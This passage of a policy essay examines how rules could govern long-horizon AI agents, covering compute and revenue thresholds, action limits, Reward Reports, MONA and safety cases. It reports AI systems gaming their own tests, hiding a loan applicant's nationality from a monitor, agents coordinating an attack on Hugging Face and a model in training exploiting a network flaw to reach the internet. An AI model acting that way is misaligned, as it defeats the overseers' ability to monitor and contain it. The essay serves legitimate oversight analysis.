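The counting rules do affect models near the EU threshold. A model that took 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train would cross it after this run. If a developer's model is already above the threshold, the Commission treats any later training by that developer as part of the same model's life, so the resulting agent remains covered.

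If another company does the later training, the guidelines normally treat it as the model's provider, with legal duties of its own, only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that this happens only in exceptional circumstances. For a model below the systemic-risk threshold, the Commission counts only the compute that directly updates the parameters. On that basis, the example run counts as 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 12% of the original 5 × 10²⁴, and the company would need about 28 million attempts to pass one third.

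The gap is wider for the most capable models. If a developer had trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP and published it for anyone to download, another company could do about 40 runs like this one before becoming the provider. The guidelines are not binding, and the one-third rule is only an indication that a modification has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so the Commission could still argue that a smaller run had done so. But a company that relied on the one-third threshold would have no reason to expect this.

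California has no one-third rule. It defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power on a model to meet the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. On a natural reading, a company does not become a frontier developer by adding 8 × 10²³ operations to someone else's model, even if that model is far above the threshold.

### How much compute now goes to reinforcement learning?

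The example run uses 16% as much compute as the original training, slightly more than the highest share Heim and Koessler knew of for a large model in 2024. xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4 in July 2025 showed a much higher share, with about as much compute going to reinforcement learning as to pre-training. Developers seldom publish this split, so it is hard to say how typical that was or what the share is for the leading models of late 2026.

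If pre-training and later training use equal amounts of computing power, a rule that counted only pre-training would miss half the total. Heim and Koessler's argument that later training is too small to matter no longer holds for such models. Their concern about the burden of measuring every version is still reasonable, especially for the many small companies that adapt a model for one purpose.

More compute also no longer reliably means a more capable model. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its earlier and less capable GPT-4.5. If so, a regulator ranking the two models by compute would have put them in the wrong order. Epoch attributed the drop in compute to OpenAI's focus on further training of a smaller model, where extra compute brought larger gains. It expected total compute to start growing again once companies scaled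 up this further training, so the reversal may have been temporary.

Heim and Koessler foresaw that pre-training might become less important, though they expected any shift to be gradual. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) accepts many criticisms of thresholds but still defends them as an easy way to spot potentially dangerous models in advance. This is a good reason to keep a threshold as one way of bringing a model to a regulator's attention, but not to assume that a model below the threshold is safe.

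### Computation after training

A model can also improve without further training if it uses more *inference compute*, the computation used to run it. It can write out a longer chain of reasoning, or try a problem many times and keep the best answer. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that if developers rely more on inference compute, training thresholds will become much less useful, because a trained model's capabilities will depend on how much compute its user uses to run it.

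In the example above, generating one attempt takes 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If customers later ran the agent a billion times at that length, they would use 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the EU threshold. None of this would count as training compute unless the developer trained a model on the results.

Limits on computing power are a particular problem for rules about long-term planning agents, since a program that searches through plans can qualify as one with little or no training. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, notes that Cohen, Kolt and colleagues themselves want to identify dangerously capable agents by the resources used to train them, but don't say how much is enough.

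A regulator could also set a threshold for inference compute, but Osogami, a researcher at IBM, gives several reasons this would not work well. Scaling laws for inference are much less established than those for training, and the benefit of more inference compute depends heavily on the task and the model. Several people may run copies of the same agent on one problem without knowing about each other, which raises the chance that one copy finds a harmful shortcut. An agent can store its results and use them later, so it is unclear where one run ends and the next begins. And an agent that keeps learning can train itself to do in one step what once required a long search, so that it reasons just as well with much less computation.

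### Limiting how long an agent acts alone

Osogami proposes that regulators limit how many actions an agent can take before a person intervenes. He observes that designers choose which actions are available to an agent, such as searching the web or calling another program, and can leave out any that are dangerous in themselves. But a long sequence of individually harmless actions can lead to a situation in which the next ordinary action does great damage.

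The limit would rise step by step. If experience has shown that sequences of up to T − 1 actions carry very low risk, a regulator could allow sequences of T actions, and then T + 1 once there was enough evidence about T. Osogami compares this to allowing models of 10²⁵ FLOP after good experience with models of 10²⁴. A developer would have to submit three things:

- a list of the actions the agent can take on its own
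- the maximum number of actions before a person steps in, and how the developer counts them
- evidence that shorter sequences are safe

Regulators could count only actions with effects outside the agent, such as commands to other software, and not the words of its reasoning. When agents work together, regulators would limit the whole network of connected actions instead of each agent's sequence.

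The proposal addresses what makes these agents worrying more directly than a FLOP count does. It would apply equally to agents that learn from reward, agents that search for plans and agents that a company has cheaply adapted from another model. It would also slow the growth of autonomy, as Osogami intends. But it would heavily burden coding agents, which may need hundreds of actions to finish one job.

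The step-by-step rule assumes that slightly longer sequences are only slightly more dangerous. In the earlier invented example, seizing control became worthwhile only beyond 50 steps, so the agent would have a perfect record up to that point. A good record on shorter sequences is more reassuring about ordinary errors that accumulate over a long session, such as forgetting an instruction.

A limit on actions doesn't necessarily shorten an agent's horizon either. If the agent cares about what happens after it stops, it can use its permitted actions to prepare for that. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did this when they passed on their notes, and a regulator who counted each agent's actions separately would have missed their shared plan. Osogami says he has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance.

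He suggests that an agent could count its own actions and shut itself down at the limit, perhaps because its objective includes the limit. Putting the counter in separate software that the agent cannot change would be safer. Regulators would also have to define human intervention, since a person who approves every request without reading it would reset the count without adding any protection.

### Counting the company's money

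Some rules also look at the size of the company. This usually decides which developers have the heaviest duties.

| Rule or proposal | Model | Company |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | No test |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
| New York's RAISE Act, as first signed | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $100 million in compute spending |
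| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Anthropic's proposed framework | "Very large models" | More than $500 million a year in AI revenue, or more than $1 billion a year in AI research spending |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) compares New York's original test with California's. New York then switched to a revenue test, which should make it easier for large developers to comply in both states, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The figures for Anthropic come from Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

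Revenue is easy to check from a company's accounts, and both states count the revenue of affiliated companies, so a developer cannot avoid the test by splitting itself up. But revenue measures a company's sales, which may have little to do with what it is training. A start-up could raise $2 billion from investors, spend most of it on a long-horizon agent and sell nothing. It would not be a large developer in California, or in New York under the amended law. The original New York test would have covered it if it had spent enough of the money on computing, and Anthropic's test would cover it if it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

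All these rules apply the company test in addition to the model test, so a very large company could do the example training run on a model below 10²⁶ operations without the result counting as a frontier model. A legislature could instead cover everything a company trains once its research spending passes some level. That would include unreleased prototypes like the one in the Hugging Face attack, without anyone having to calculate the compute used for each model. It would still miss a small company that trained a downloaded model.

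California may change its definitions. Its Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, and the first report is due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* says the department must consider whether a developer can tell in advance if the law will apply, how simple this is to work out, and whether outsiders can verify it. Revenue does well on all three criteria. An agent's reward and the length of its training episodes are hard for outsiders to verify, because normally only the developer knows them.

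### Watching the hardware

Governments could also monitor chips, which are harder to hide than software. Heim and Koessler suggest that companies that rent out computing power could help verify what developers report. A provider knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, so it can estimate the compute without seeing the model or its training data.

In 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI required companies to report large computing clusters as well as large training runs. The threshold for clusters was a capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second, about that of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. President Trump later repealed the order.

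The table below shows how long H100 chips would take to do different amounts of training at half their maximum speed, the rate the Commission assumes in its sample calculations.

| Training compute | 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10²³ FLOP (the example run) | 19 days | 4.5 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (EU threshold) | 234 days | 2.3 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (California and New York) | 6.4 years | 23 days |

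The example run needs about 450,000 chip-hours. At $1.80 an hour, the rental price Heim and Koessler assumed, this would cost about $800,000. The real cost would be higher, because chips usually run less efficiently when they generate text, and the company would also have to pay for staff, failed runs and the computers that host the tasks. Many companies could still afford it. So although oversight of the largest clusters can cover the training of the most capable new models, it could easily miss the later training that gives an existing model a long horizon.

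Export controls limit who can buy the chips. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, but none had shipped. Nvidia has since said it has stopped shipping its H200, one of the approved chips, to China. On 16 November, the department issued an interim rule on a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through data centres in other countries. Members of Congress want to add further limits to the annual defence bill. One proposal would stop Chinese customers from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely, with no end date.

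These controls may delay the training of very large models in China. They do not affect what American companies train, and even with strict controls it would be hard to keep a thousand chips from a determined buyer. Lau and colleagues also report that Nvidia now requires some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are. This could help detect smuggling, but it doesn't show what the chips are being used for.

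Finding out what a cluster is training is much harder than measuring how much it computes. In reinforcement learning, many of the chips generate attempts at tasks, which can look to the data centre's owner much like a model answering customers' questions. The owner might notice the bursts of communication between chips when the model updates its parameters, but a developer could generate the attempts in one data centre and update the model in another.

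Yonadav Shavit proposed a more direct method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would keep records that let an inspector confirm how training had produced it. Governments would also track the supply of chips, so that nobody could secretly collect enough for a large run. To check reinforcement learning this way, an inspector would need a record of what the agent did in each episode, how the training environment responded and what reward it gave. These records would also show how long the episodes were and which behaviour earned reward, which an inspector can't learn from counting operations.

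## What could rules require of the training itself?

Shavit's records would help an inspector only after training. A simpler rule would make developers write down the reward and the horizon before training, and explain why they chose them. Gilbert and colleagues proposed this in 2022 and called the documents *Reward Reports*. The reports build on model cards and datasheets, short documents in which developers describe a finished model or a data set.

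### Reward Reports

Gilbert and colleagues want designers to document four choices, each with a typical risk. One is the horizon, or how far ahead the agent plans. A self-driving car that plans a few seconds ahead reacts to signs and obstacles, while one that plans much further ahead can choose a whole route. As the horizon lengthens, the agent can also benefit from information that people never meant it to have, a risk Gilbert and colleagues call "inappropriate flow". A video app that planned weeks ahead would benefit from knowing when a user was losing interest, and could learn to intervene.

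The risk in defining a reward is reward hacking. Designers can look for it by removing one part of the reward at a time, retraining the agent and seeing how its behaviour changes. Gilbert and colleagues want them to record how they did this, over what horizon, and which measures they rejected. The report should also include measurements of behaviour that the reward leaves out, because an agent that exploits its reward will score well on it.

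Designers also limit what the agent can observe and do, which makes learning faster. Tesla, for example, decided to rely on cameras alone for its driving software, while its competitor Waymo combines cameras with radar and laser sensors. Gilbert and colleagues complain that Tesla published nothing on how this decision affected, for instance, the distance its cars keep from other vehicles. If one company's cars dominated the roads, public bodies might redesign the roads to suit that company's sensors. Gilbert and colleagues call this risk "regulatory capture", a term that normally means an agency has come to serve the industry it oversees.

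The last choice is whether to train several agents together. The risk is that a measure stops being useful once others adapt to it, which is known as Goodhart's law. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs reacted to one another and briefly caused a trillion-dollar loss on the stock market. Gilbert and colleagues want designers of such systems to show that losses would stay contained, and to specify simulations in which regulators can check the agents' behaviour. One company's report may not be enough. In the experiment by Calvano and colleagues, collusion arose from the two pricing programs together, even though each firm could truthfully have written that its program maximised its own profit and observed only the last pair of prices.

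Designers would also have to state in advance what would make them revise the report. Gilbert and colleagues have in mind new findings about the system's performance, the setting it operates in, or how each affects the other. For example, if video makers turn to outrage because the recommender promotes it, the report is out of date even though nobody has changed the program.

A short report for the imaginary video app might look like this, with invented figures:

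| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Help users find videos they are glad to have watched |
| Horizon | γ = 0.99 per video, an effective horizon of 100 videos, or five days for someone who watches 20 a day. Rejected: 0.9, which favoured lurid clips, and 0.999, which shifted users' tastes in simulation |
| Reward | Minutes watched, up to 60 after the user last touched the screen, minus 20 if the user later marks the video as a waste of time. Rejected: all minutes watched, because recordings of rain scored highest |
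| Information and actions | Observes what the user watches and skips in the app, but not location, contacts or other apps. Picks the next video. Cannot send notifications or write to the watch-time log |
| Other agents | An advertising program learns from the same users |
| Measured but not rewarded | Monthly survey of regret; share of viewing after midnight |
| Revision | When γ, the reward or the data change; when users regret more than 15% of their viewing; when another learning program is added; at least every six months |

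An official who read this could ask why the company chose five days, or test the claim that the program cannot write to the log. A compute threshold would not lead an official to do either.

The format fits a recommender better than a language-model agent. Developers train language-model agents on many kinds of task, often with a separate scoring program for each, so there is no single reward to put in the table. They could instead report the range of episode lengths, the kinds of scoring they used and how many scoring programs they tested for loopholes.

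A Reward Report also describes what the designers meant to reward. Nobody at OpenAI would have written in advance that training would sometimes reward agents for exploiting their environment, so the report would have to include what the developer found when it examined earlier runs. A company could also disclose a discount factor of 0.9999 and still train the agent, because disclosure doesn't forbid anything. Gilbert and colleagues rely on auditors, regulators and courts to use the reports, which works only if those bodies have grounds to object.

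### Agents that look only a short way ahead

A stricter rule would limit what developers can train an agent to pursue. The simplest example is Cohen's sealed-room agent, which can earn no more reward once the door opens. It would gain nothing by persuading the person inside to install a program elsewhere that raised its reward, because the person would have to open the door to do it.

The agent could still flatter or mislead the person in the room to get better ratings. It could also be wrong about where its reward comes from. The hypothesis "my reward is the number in this computer's memory when the door opens" fits the same data as "my reward is the number in this computer's memory a week later". An agent that believed the second would have a reason to influence the outside world, so the designers would have to make such hypotheses implausible to it. The setup also has a practical limit,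 since a coding agent that has to download software and communicate with other programs cannot work in a sealed room.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tried to keep the short horizon without giving up long tasks. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest value of

reward now + γ × next reward + γ² × the reward after that + …

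MONA favours the action with the highest value of

reward now + approval now

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a model trained on people's judgements or something slower, such as a research project. The estimate must not depend on how the action turned out. The agent has a discount factor of 0 and a horizon of one step, but it can still learn to choose actions for their long-term effects, because the overseer's estimates take those effects into account.

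In the earlier watch-time log example, a long enough horizon made breaking in worth more than honest work, so ordinary training could favour it. Under MONA, the first step towards the break-in earns no immediate reward, and an overseer who sees no use in it gives it no approval. An honest pick earns 0.5 plus whatever the overseer thinks it is worth. The first step therefore gets no reward that would lead training to strengthen it, even if nobody recognises it as part of a break-in.

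Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this. When a MONA agent acts, it has an incentive to control the current situation, reward and approval, but no later situation or reward, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of them. The MONA agent can therefore still gain by making a bad action look good to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues call this single-step reward hacking and say other methods have to deal with it.

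### What MONA achieved in experiments

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three artificial settings. In the first, a small language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote a program to pass them. The model earned reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the task well. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct tests that all had the same answer, so that a trivial program could pass. It earned high measured reward but did badly on better tests that the researchers had withheld. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but did much better on the withheld tests. This held on average over ten runs of each method.

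In the second setting, a model rewrote a loan application and then decided whether to accept it. The applicant's nationality helped predict how the loan would perform, and a monitor checked for any mention of it. Under ordinary training, the model learned to encode the nationality in the rewritten text in a way the monitor missed. In the third setting, a simple program moved blocks around a grid while a camera tracked its score, and the program learned to score twice by obstructing the camera. MONA prevented the hack in both settings.

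Agents also behaved better when the overseer had better foresight, and even fairly noisy judgements could work well. But when the overseer's approval depended on outcomes, the reward hacking could return.

These experiments show that the mechanism works where researchers have built the trap themselves. The two settings with language models had only two steps each, and the longer sequences came from the toy grid. The experiments therefore provide little evidence of how MONA would perform on a software project with hundreds of steps.

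MONA also has a drawback that grows with the agent's ability. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players took for a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained by approval would not learn such a move if its overseer thought it was a mistake. It would avoid harmful strategies that people can't understand, but also excellent ones. MONA would also be less convenient for developers, because a program can check whether finished code works without anyone judging the hundreds of steps that led to it.

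In January 2025, eighteen months before the Hugging Face attack, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA to train the systems of the time, because the risks from those systems were limited. A regulator might now weigh the risks differently. However, MONA might not have prevented the attack, because it removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning creates. A model could still pursue reward hacks because of a "character" it acquired in other training.

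### An AI without goals

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues made a more radical proposal in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They wanted developers to build a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would form theories to account for the data, and another would use them to answer questions, giving each answer a probability. Neither part would earn reward for what happened after people read the answer.

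A Scientist AI could help researchers choose experiments. It could also act as a guardrail for an ordinary agent by estimating how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and blocking it if the risk is too high. For this to work, it would have to judge the agent's plans well without having learned to plan for a goal of its own.

The main difficulty is that a good predictor is easy to turn into an agent. Someone could write a program that repeatedly queries the predictor for the action most likely to make the most money over the next ten years, then carries it out. That system would be a long-term planning agent in Cohen's sense, although no part of it had been trained by reinforcement learning. A rule would therefore have to cover how people use the predictor as well as how developers train it. Companies also earn money by selling agents, so few would choose to build predictors instead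 unless a law or their customers required it.

### What an inspector could verify

An inspector who can read the training code and logs can confirm the discount factor and the episode length. For the sealed-room agent, the inspector would also have to check the room and its connections.

An inspector would need to make two further checks for MONA. It is easy to confirm that the code credits each step only with its own reward and approval. It is harder to confirm that the overseer judged each action without knowing the result. Time-stamped records would help if the overseer is a person. If it is a model, the developer may have trained it on records of which actions led to success, so the inspector would also need the overseer's training data.

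A developer could also stretch the meaning of "step" by letting the agent write a whole program before anyone judges it. Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending whenever a reward arrives or the environment responds in a way the agent could react to. That definition would work in a regulation, though they admit that a single step is also hard to evaluate if it is very long or consequential.

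For a Scientist AI, an inspector could confirm that training rewarded only accurate answers. This would not prove that the finished model had no goals, because a model can acquire habits that nobody intended to reward. All these checks also assume that the inspected training run produced the model in use, which Shavit's snapshots are meant to establish. But unlike tests of the finished agent, these checks work even if the agent can recognise a test.

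### Safety cases

Regulators could let developers choose their methods but require them to show that a training run is safe enough to start or continue. Other industries do this with a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to the development of AI systems, including training and fine-tuning.

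A safety case for a training run might start with the claim that two more weeks of training will not let the model affect anything outside the company. Supporting claims might be that the training computers have no route to the internet, that teams that tried to find one failed, and that staff would notice an escape in time to stop it. Each claim needs evidence, so a critic can challenge a particular claim instead of arguing about whether the company is generally careful.

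Engineers have used safety cases for decades in fields such as aerospace and nuclear power, as Feakins and colleagues note. Britain extended them to offshore oil after 167 people died on the Piper Alpha platform in 1988. The operator writes the case and may not run a platform until the regulator accepts it.

Safety cases can also fail badly. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died, although contractors and the Ministry of Defence had recently completed a safety case for the type. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the people responsible had treated the safety case as paperwork because they assumed the Nimrod was safe after flying successfully for 30 years. A developer could easily make the same mistake by assuming an agent is safe because it has passed its tests.

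### The pauses of 2026

AI companies began to move towards this approach after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring, which it estimated would use about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it trained and tested at a smaller scale, and said it now required stronger evidence of alignment throughout training. It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*.

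A second pause followed within weeks, when OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model in training exploited a network misconfiguration to get limited internet access. Singh, in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, dates the incident to 2 September and the restart of reinforcement learning to 1 October. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* dates the incident to 20 September and says the pause lasted 11 days. The 20 September date is probably right, since 11 days later is 1 October, the restart date Singh gives.

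Anthropic announced in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Anthropic separately delayed the pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks, a decision the company said was unrelated to any security incident.

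These pauses show that a company can stop reinforcement learning at short notice and start again. They were voluntary, and the companies themselves decided when it was safe to resume.

### What OpenAI would require before a run

On 28 September, during its second pause, OpenAI published guidelines for such decisions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be required to continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because they are hard to write as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power when new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

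The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants people and AI agents to review the training data and graders to penalise models that exploit their environment. Developers should measure how often a model recognises tests and set the rates that would block further progress. Automated graders should not see the model's written reasoning, because a model that loses reward for writing down a plan to cheat may learn to cheat without writing the plan down.

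thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* lists other measures that concern who makes decisions about a training run. Staff would write dissents imagining how the run might go wrong, and the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would have to approve the run. The company would need to be able to pause a run and return to an earlier version of the model. After a serious incident, it would investigate the cause and disclose what it found.

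The guidelines cover only reinforcement-learning training, not how people use the model inside or outside the company. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI had gone further in its own research, requiring every research job in which a model acts as an agent to be linked to an approved safety case.

### Can outsiders trust the argument?

The developer writes the safety case and, at OpenAI, also approves it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them. A company can also disband its internal safety groups. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that the team was the third safety team OpenAI had dismantled. thezvi would give the board and members of the technical staff a veto as well, so that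 one level of management does not decide alone.

It makes sense for the developer to write the first draft because it knows the system best. Oil companies also write their own first drafts, but they have to convince someone outside the company, and the developer does not.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, concedes that the company cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. During training, OpenAI therefore relies more on isolating and monitoring the model, and it now trains its frontier models without live internet access. This is reasonable, because outsiders can test these safeguards more easily than they can test a model's dispositions, but it also means that outsiders should test them. According to Singh, METR and Redwood Research said on 22 October, three weeks after OpenAI had resumed training, that they had found several new vulnerabilities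 in its internal systems.

Containment also protects people only from what a model does during the training run. A perfectly isolated run could still produce an agent that seeks reward over long periods, which the developer might then release. The part of a safety case most relevant to Cohen's concern is therefore its account of what training rewards and over what horizon. A Reward Report could supply much of that evidence. The model also changes as it learns, so a case written at the start is about a model that does not exist yet. A developer could renew the case at fixed points, but would have to commit in advance to stopping if the new evidence was worse.

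thezvi considers OpenAI's list far better than current practice but doubts that it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about listing risks one by one, since a capable agent may find one that nobody listed. He also wants any attempt at misconduct to count as an incident, even if safeguards stop it or the model gives up. This would be a useful rule, because a blocked attempt reveals as much about the agent's tendencies as a successful one.

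thezvi also quotes Sean Heelan, a security researcher, who thinks OpenAI wrongly assumes that its reinforcement learning must go ahead and then tries to minimize incidents. Heelan would allow training only if the company can guarantee that the training will not interfere with other people's systems. thezvi would accept some expected damage if the company could easily afford it and paid for it, but not if the possible damage had no limit. On either view, a safety case has to state both how much harm the run could do and how likely that harm is.

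### Outside review and published criteria

The public cannot check any of this if the safety case stays inside the company. Outside review partly helps. OpenAI signed agreements in November with evaluators who will examine models during training and internal use, to complement its safety cases, thezvi reports. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will assess alignment and monitoring with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. Readers will then have an independent account of at least one long run. But evaluators who can write a critical report still lack the offshore regulator's power to refuse to let work continue.

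Published criteria would let outsiders judge whether a company had kept to its own standard. In an essay reported at the start of December 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide capability thresholds. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes how developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before crossing each threshold. Altman and Brockman argued that common standards would stop careful companies from falling behind. OpenAI had accepted a competitive disadvantage when it paused in September, without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

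They suggested basing the thresholds partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better models have lower values. InfoCom, relying on TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, which come from its internal code.

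Perplexity is a particularly poor guide to long-horizon agents. A company could put a model through 10 million attempts at long software tasks, as in the earlier example, and make it a much better agent with little or no improvement in how well it predicts text. Thresholds based on perplexity would then miss the training that matters most here, as would thresholds based on pre-training compute. Altman and Brockman also want other evaluations, and they want the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor the model. Those criteria are closer to what a regulator needs to know about such an agent, but Altman and Brockman left open who would enforce the thresholds and what part governments would play.

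## What do the laws now in force require?

The European Union and California already regulate the developers of the largest AI models, and New York's rules take effect on 1 January 2027. These laws mainly require developers to assess risks, document what they find and report serious incidents. None of them restricts the reward or the horizon a developer may choose.

Product laws usually apply from the moment a company sells a product. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test, and most were copies of a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. To cover agents like these, a law has to apply during training and internal deployment (a developer's use of a model inside its own organisation).

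### What the EU requires

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", identified partly by a compute threshold. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, and protect the models against theft. Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, also requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

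Some duties begin during training. A developer must notify the AI Office when it expects a model in training to cross the threshold (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). The developer must also keep technical documentation and hand it over on request. An annex to the Act requires this documentation to cover the main design choices, the reasons for them and "what the model is designed to optimise for". The last item is close to requiring a Reward Report, but it is one phrase in a long list. The developer of a language-model agent could answer it with a sentence about helpfulness and leave out the scoring programs and episode length.

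A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta has refused to sign.

Signatories must assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The Code also lists model features that can create systemic risk, including the ability to plan over long horizons, the ability to evade oversight, and a tendency to seek power or resist changes to the model's goals. Cohen's argument rests mostly on these features. Developers must also test how a model behaves as part of an agent that uses tools and pursues a goal over many steps.

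Each signatory writes a framework explaining how it will find and reduce these risks. By the time it releases a model, it normally has to give the AI Office a report on the test results and safeguards. If it finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment.

The Code offers much less on preventing loss of control. Gardhouse and colleagues found no specific measures for controlling agents, such as emergency stops, and only a brief reference to making a model's reasoning transparent. Developers choose the safeguards they consider "appropriate" and justify the choice. A company that reports that its agent plans far ahead and can evade oversight could therefore choose its own remedy and still comply.

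OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses for both the Code and California's law, divides loss of control into three tiers. A tier 1 model can reliably finish well-defined coding tasks and deceives people only in narrow situations under heavy prompting. A tier 2 model has about the same impact as a human expert on long projects and can reliably evade many kinds of test, as well as monitors that read its reasoning. A tier 3 model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods, and monitoring can no longer rule out that it is evading control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI systems that improve themselves.

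The tiers classify models by what they can do, so two models with the same abilities would be in the same tier even if one had learned from ten-minute episodes and the other from week-long ones. Tier 2 is also hard to test for, because a model that can evade many kinds of test might evade the test for Tier 2.

### Models that never reach the market

*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes the Commission as saying that its rules apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". This reading is natural for a model that a company plans to sell but harder to defend for one that will never leave the company. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. Its preamble also exempts models that a company uses only internally, if this use is not essential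 to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights.

A company could train a long-horizon agent for internal AI research, never sell access to it, and argue that the company has no obligations to the AI Office. This argument is weaker if the agent helps build the models the company sells, because the agent's work is then arguably essential to a product.

Legal opinion is divided on whether the Act applies to the tests behind the summer's attacks. *Hugging-Face-Hack*, a German article from Hardwareluxx that draws on Euronews, reports that experts think it does not. A Commission official disagreed, saying that the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test and affects the EU market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher whom Soares interviewed, points out that the Act is a product law built around "placing on the market", so using its powers on unreleased models raises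 difficult questions of interpretation.

The official's reading would make the Act apply after an escape, but it would not help the AI Office check an internal agent before anything went wrong. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that scientific advisers are calling for stronger oversight of models that companies develop for internal use.

### Rules written before agents

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and education. Lawmakers have postponed these rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) found gaps in how the Act deals with agents' performance, misuse, privacy, fairness and oversight.

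The performance rules are written for tasks that have a correct answer. An agent that allocates housing assistance has to balance speed, fairness and fraud prevention, so there may be no single right decision to check it against. To prevent misuse, the Act requires the companies that build high-risk systems to guard against familiar attacks such as corrupted training data, but it doesn't mention instructions hidden in a web page, which can lead an agent to steal its own user's password.

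The privacy rules are written for developers who can check a fixed data set before release, but an agent keeps collecting information as it works. The main tool for fairness is an assessment of the effect on people's rights, which does not cover many private uses, such as hiring. These assessments are also done only occasionally, and an agent's behaviour may change between them.

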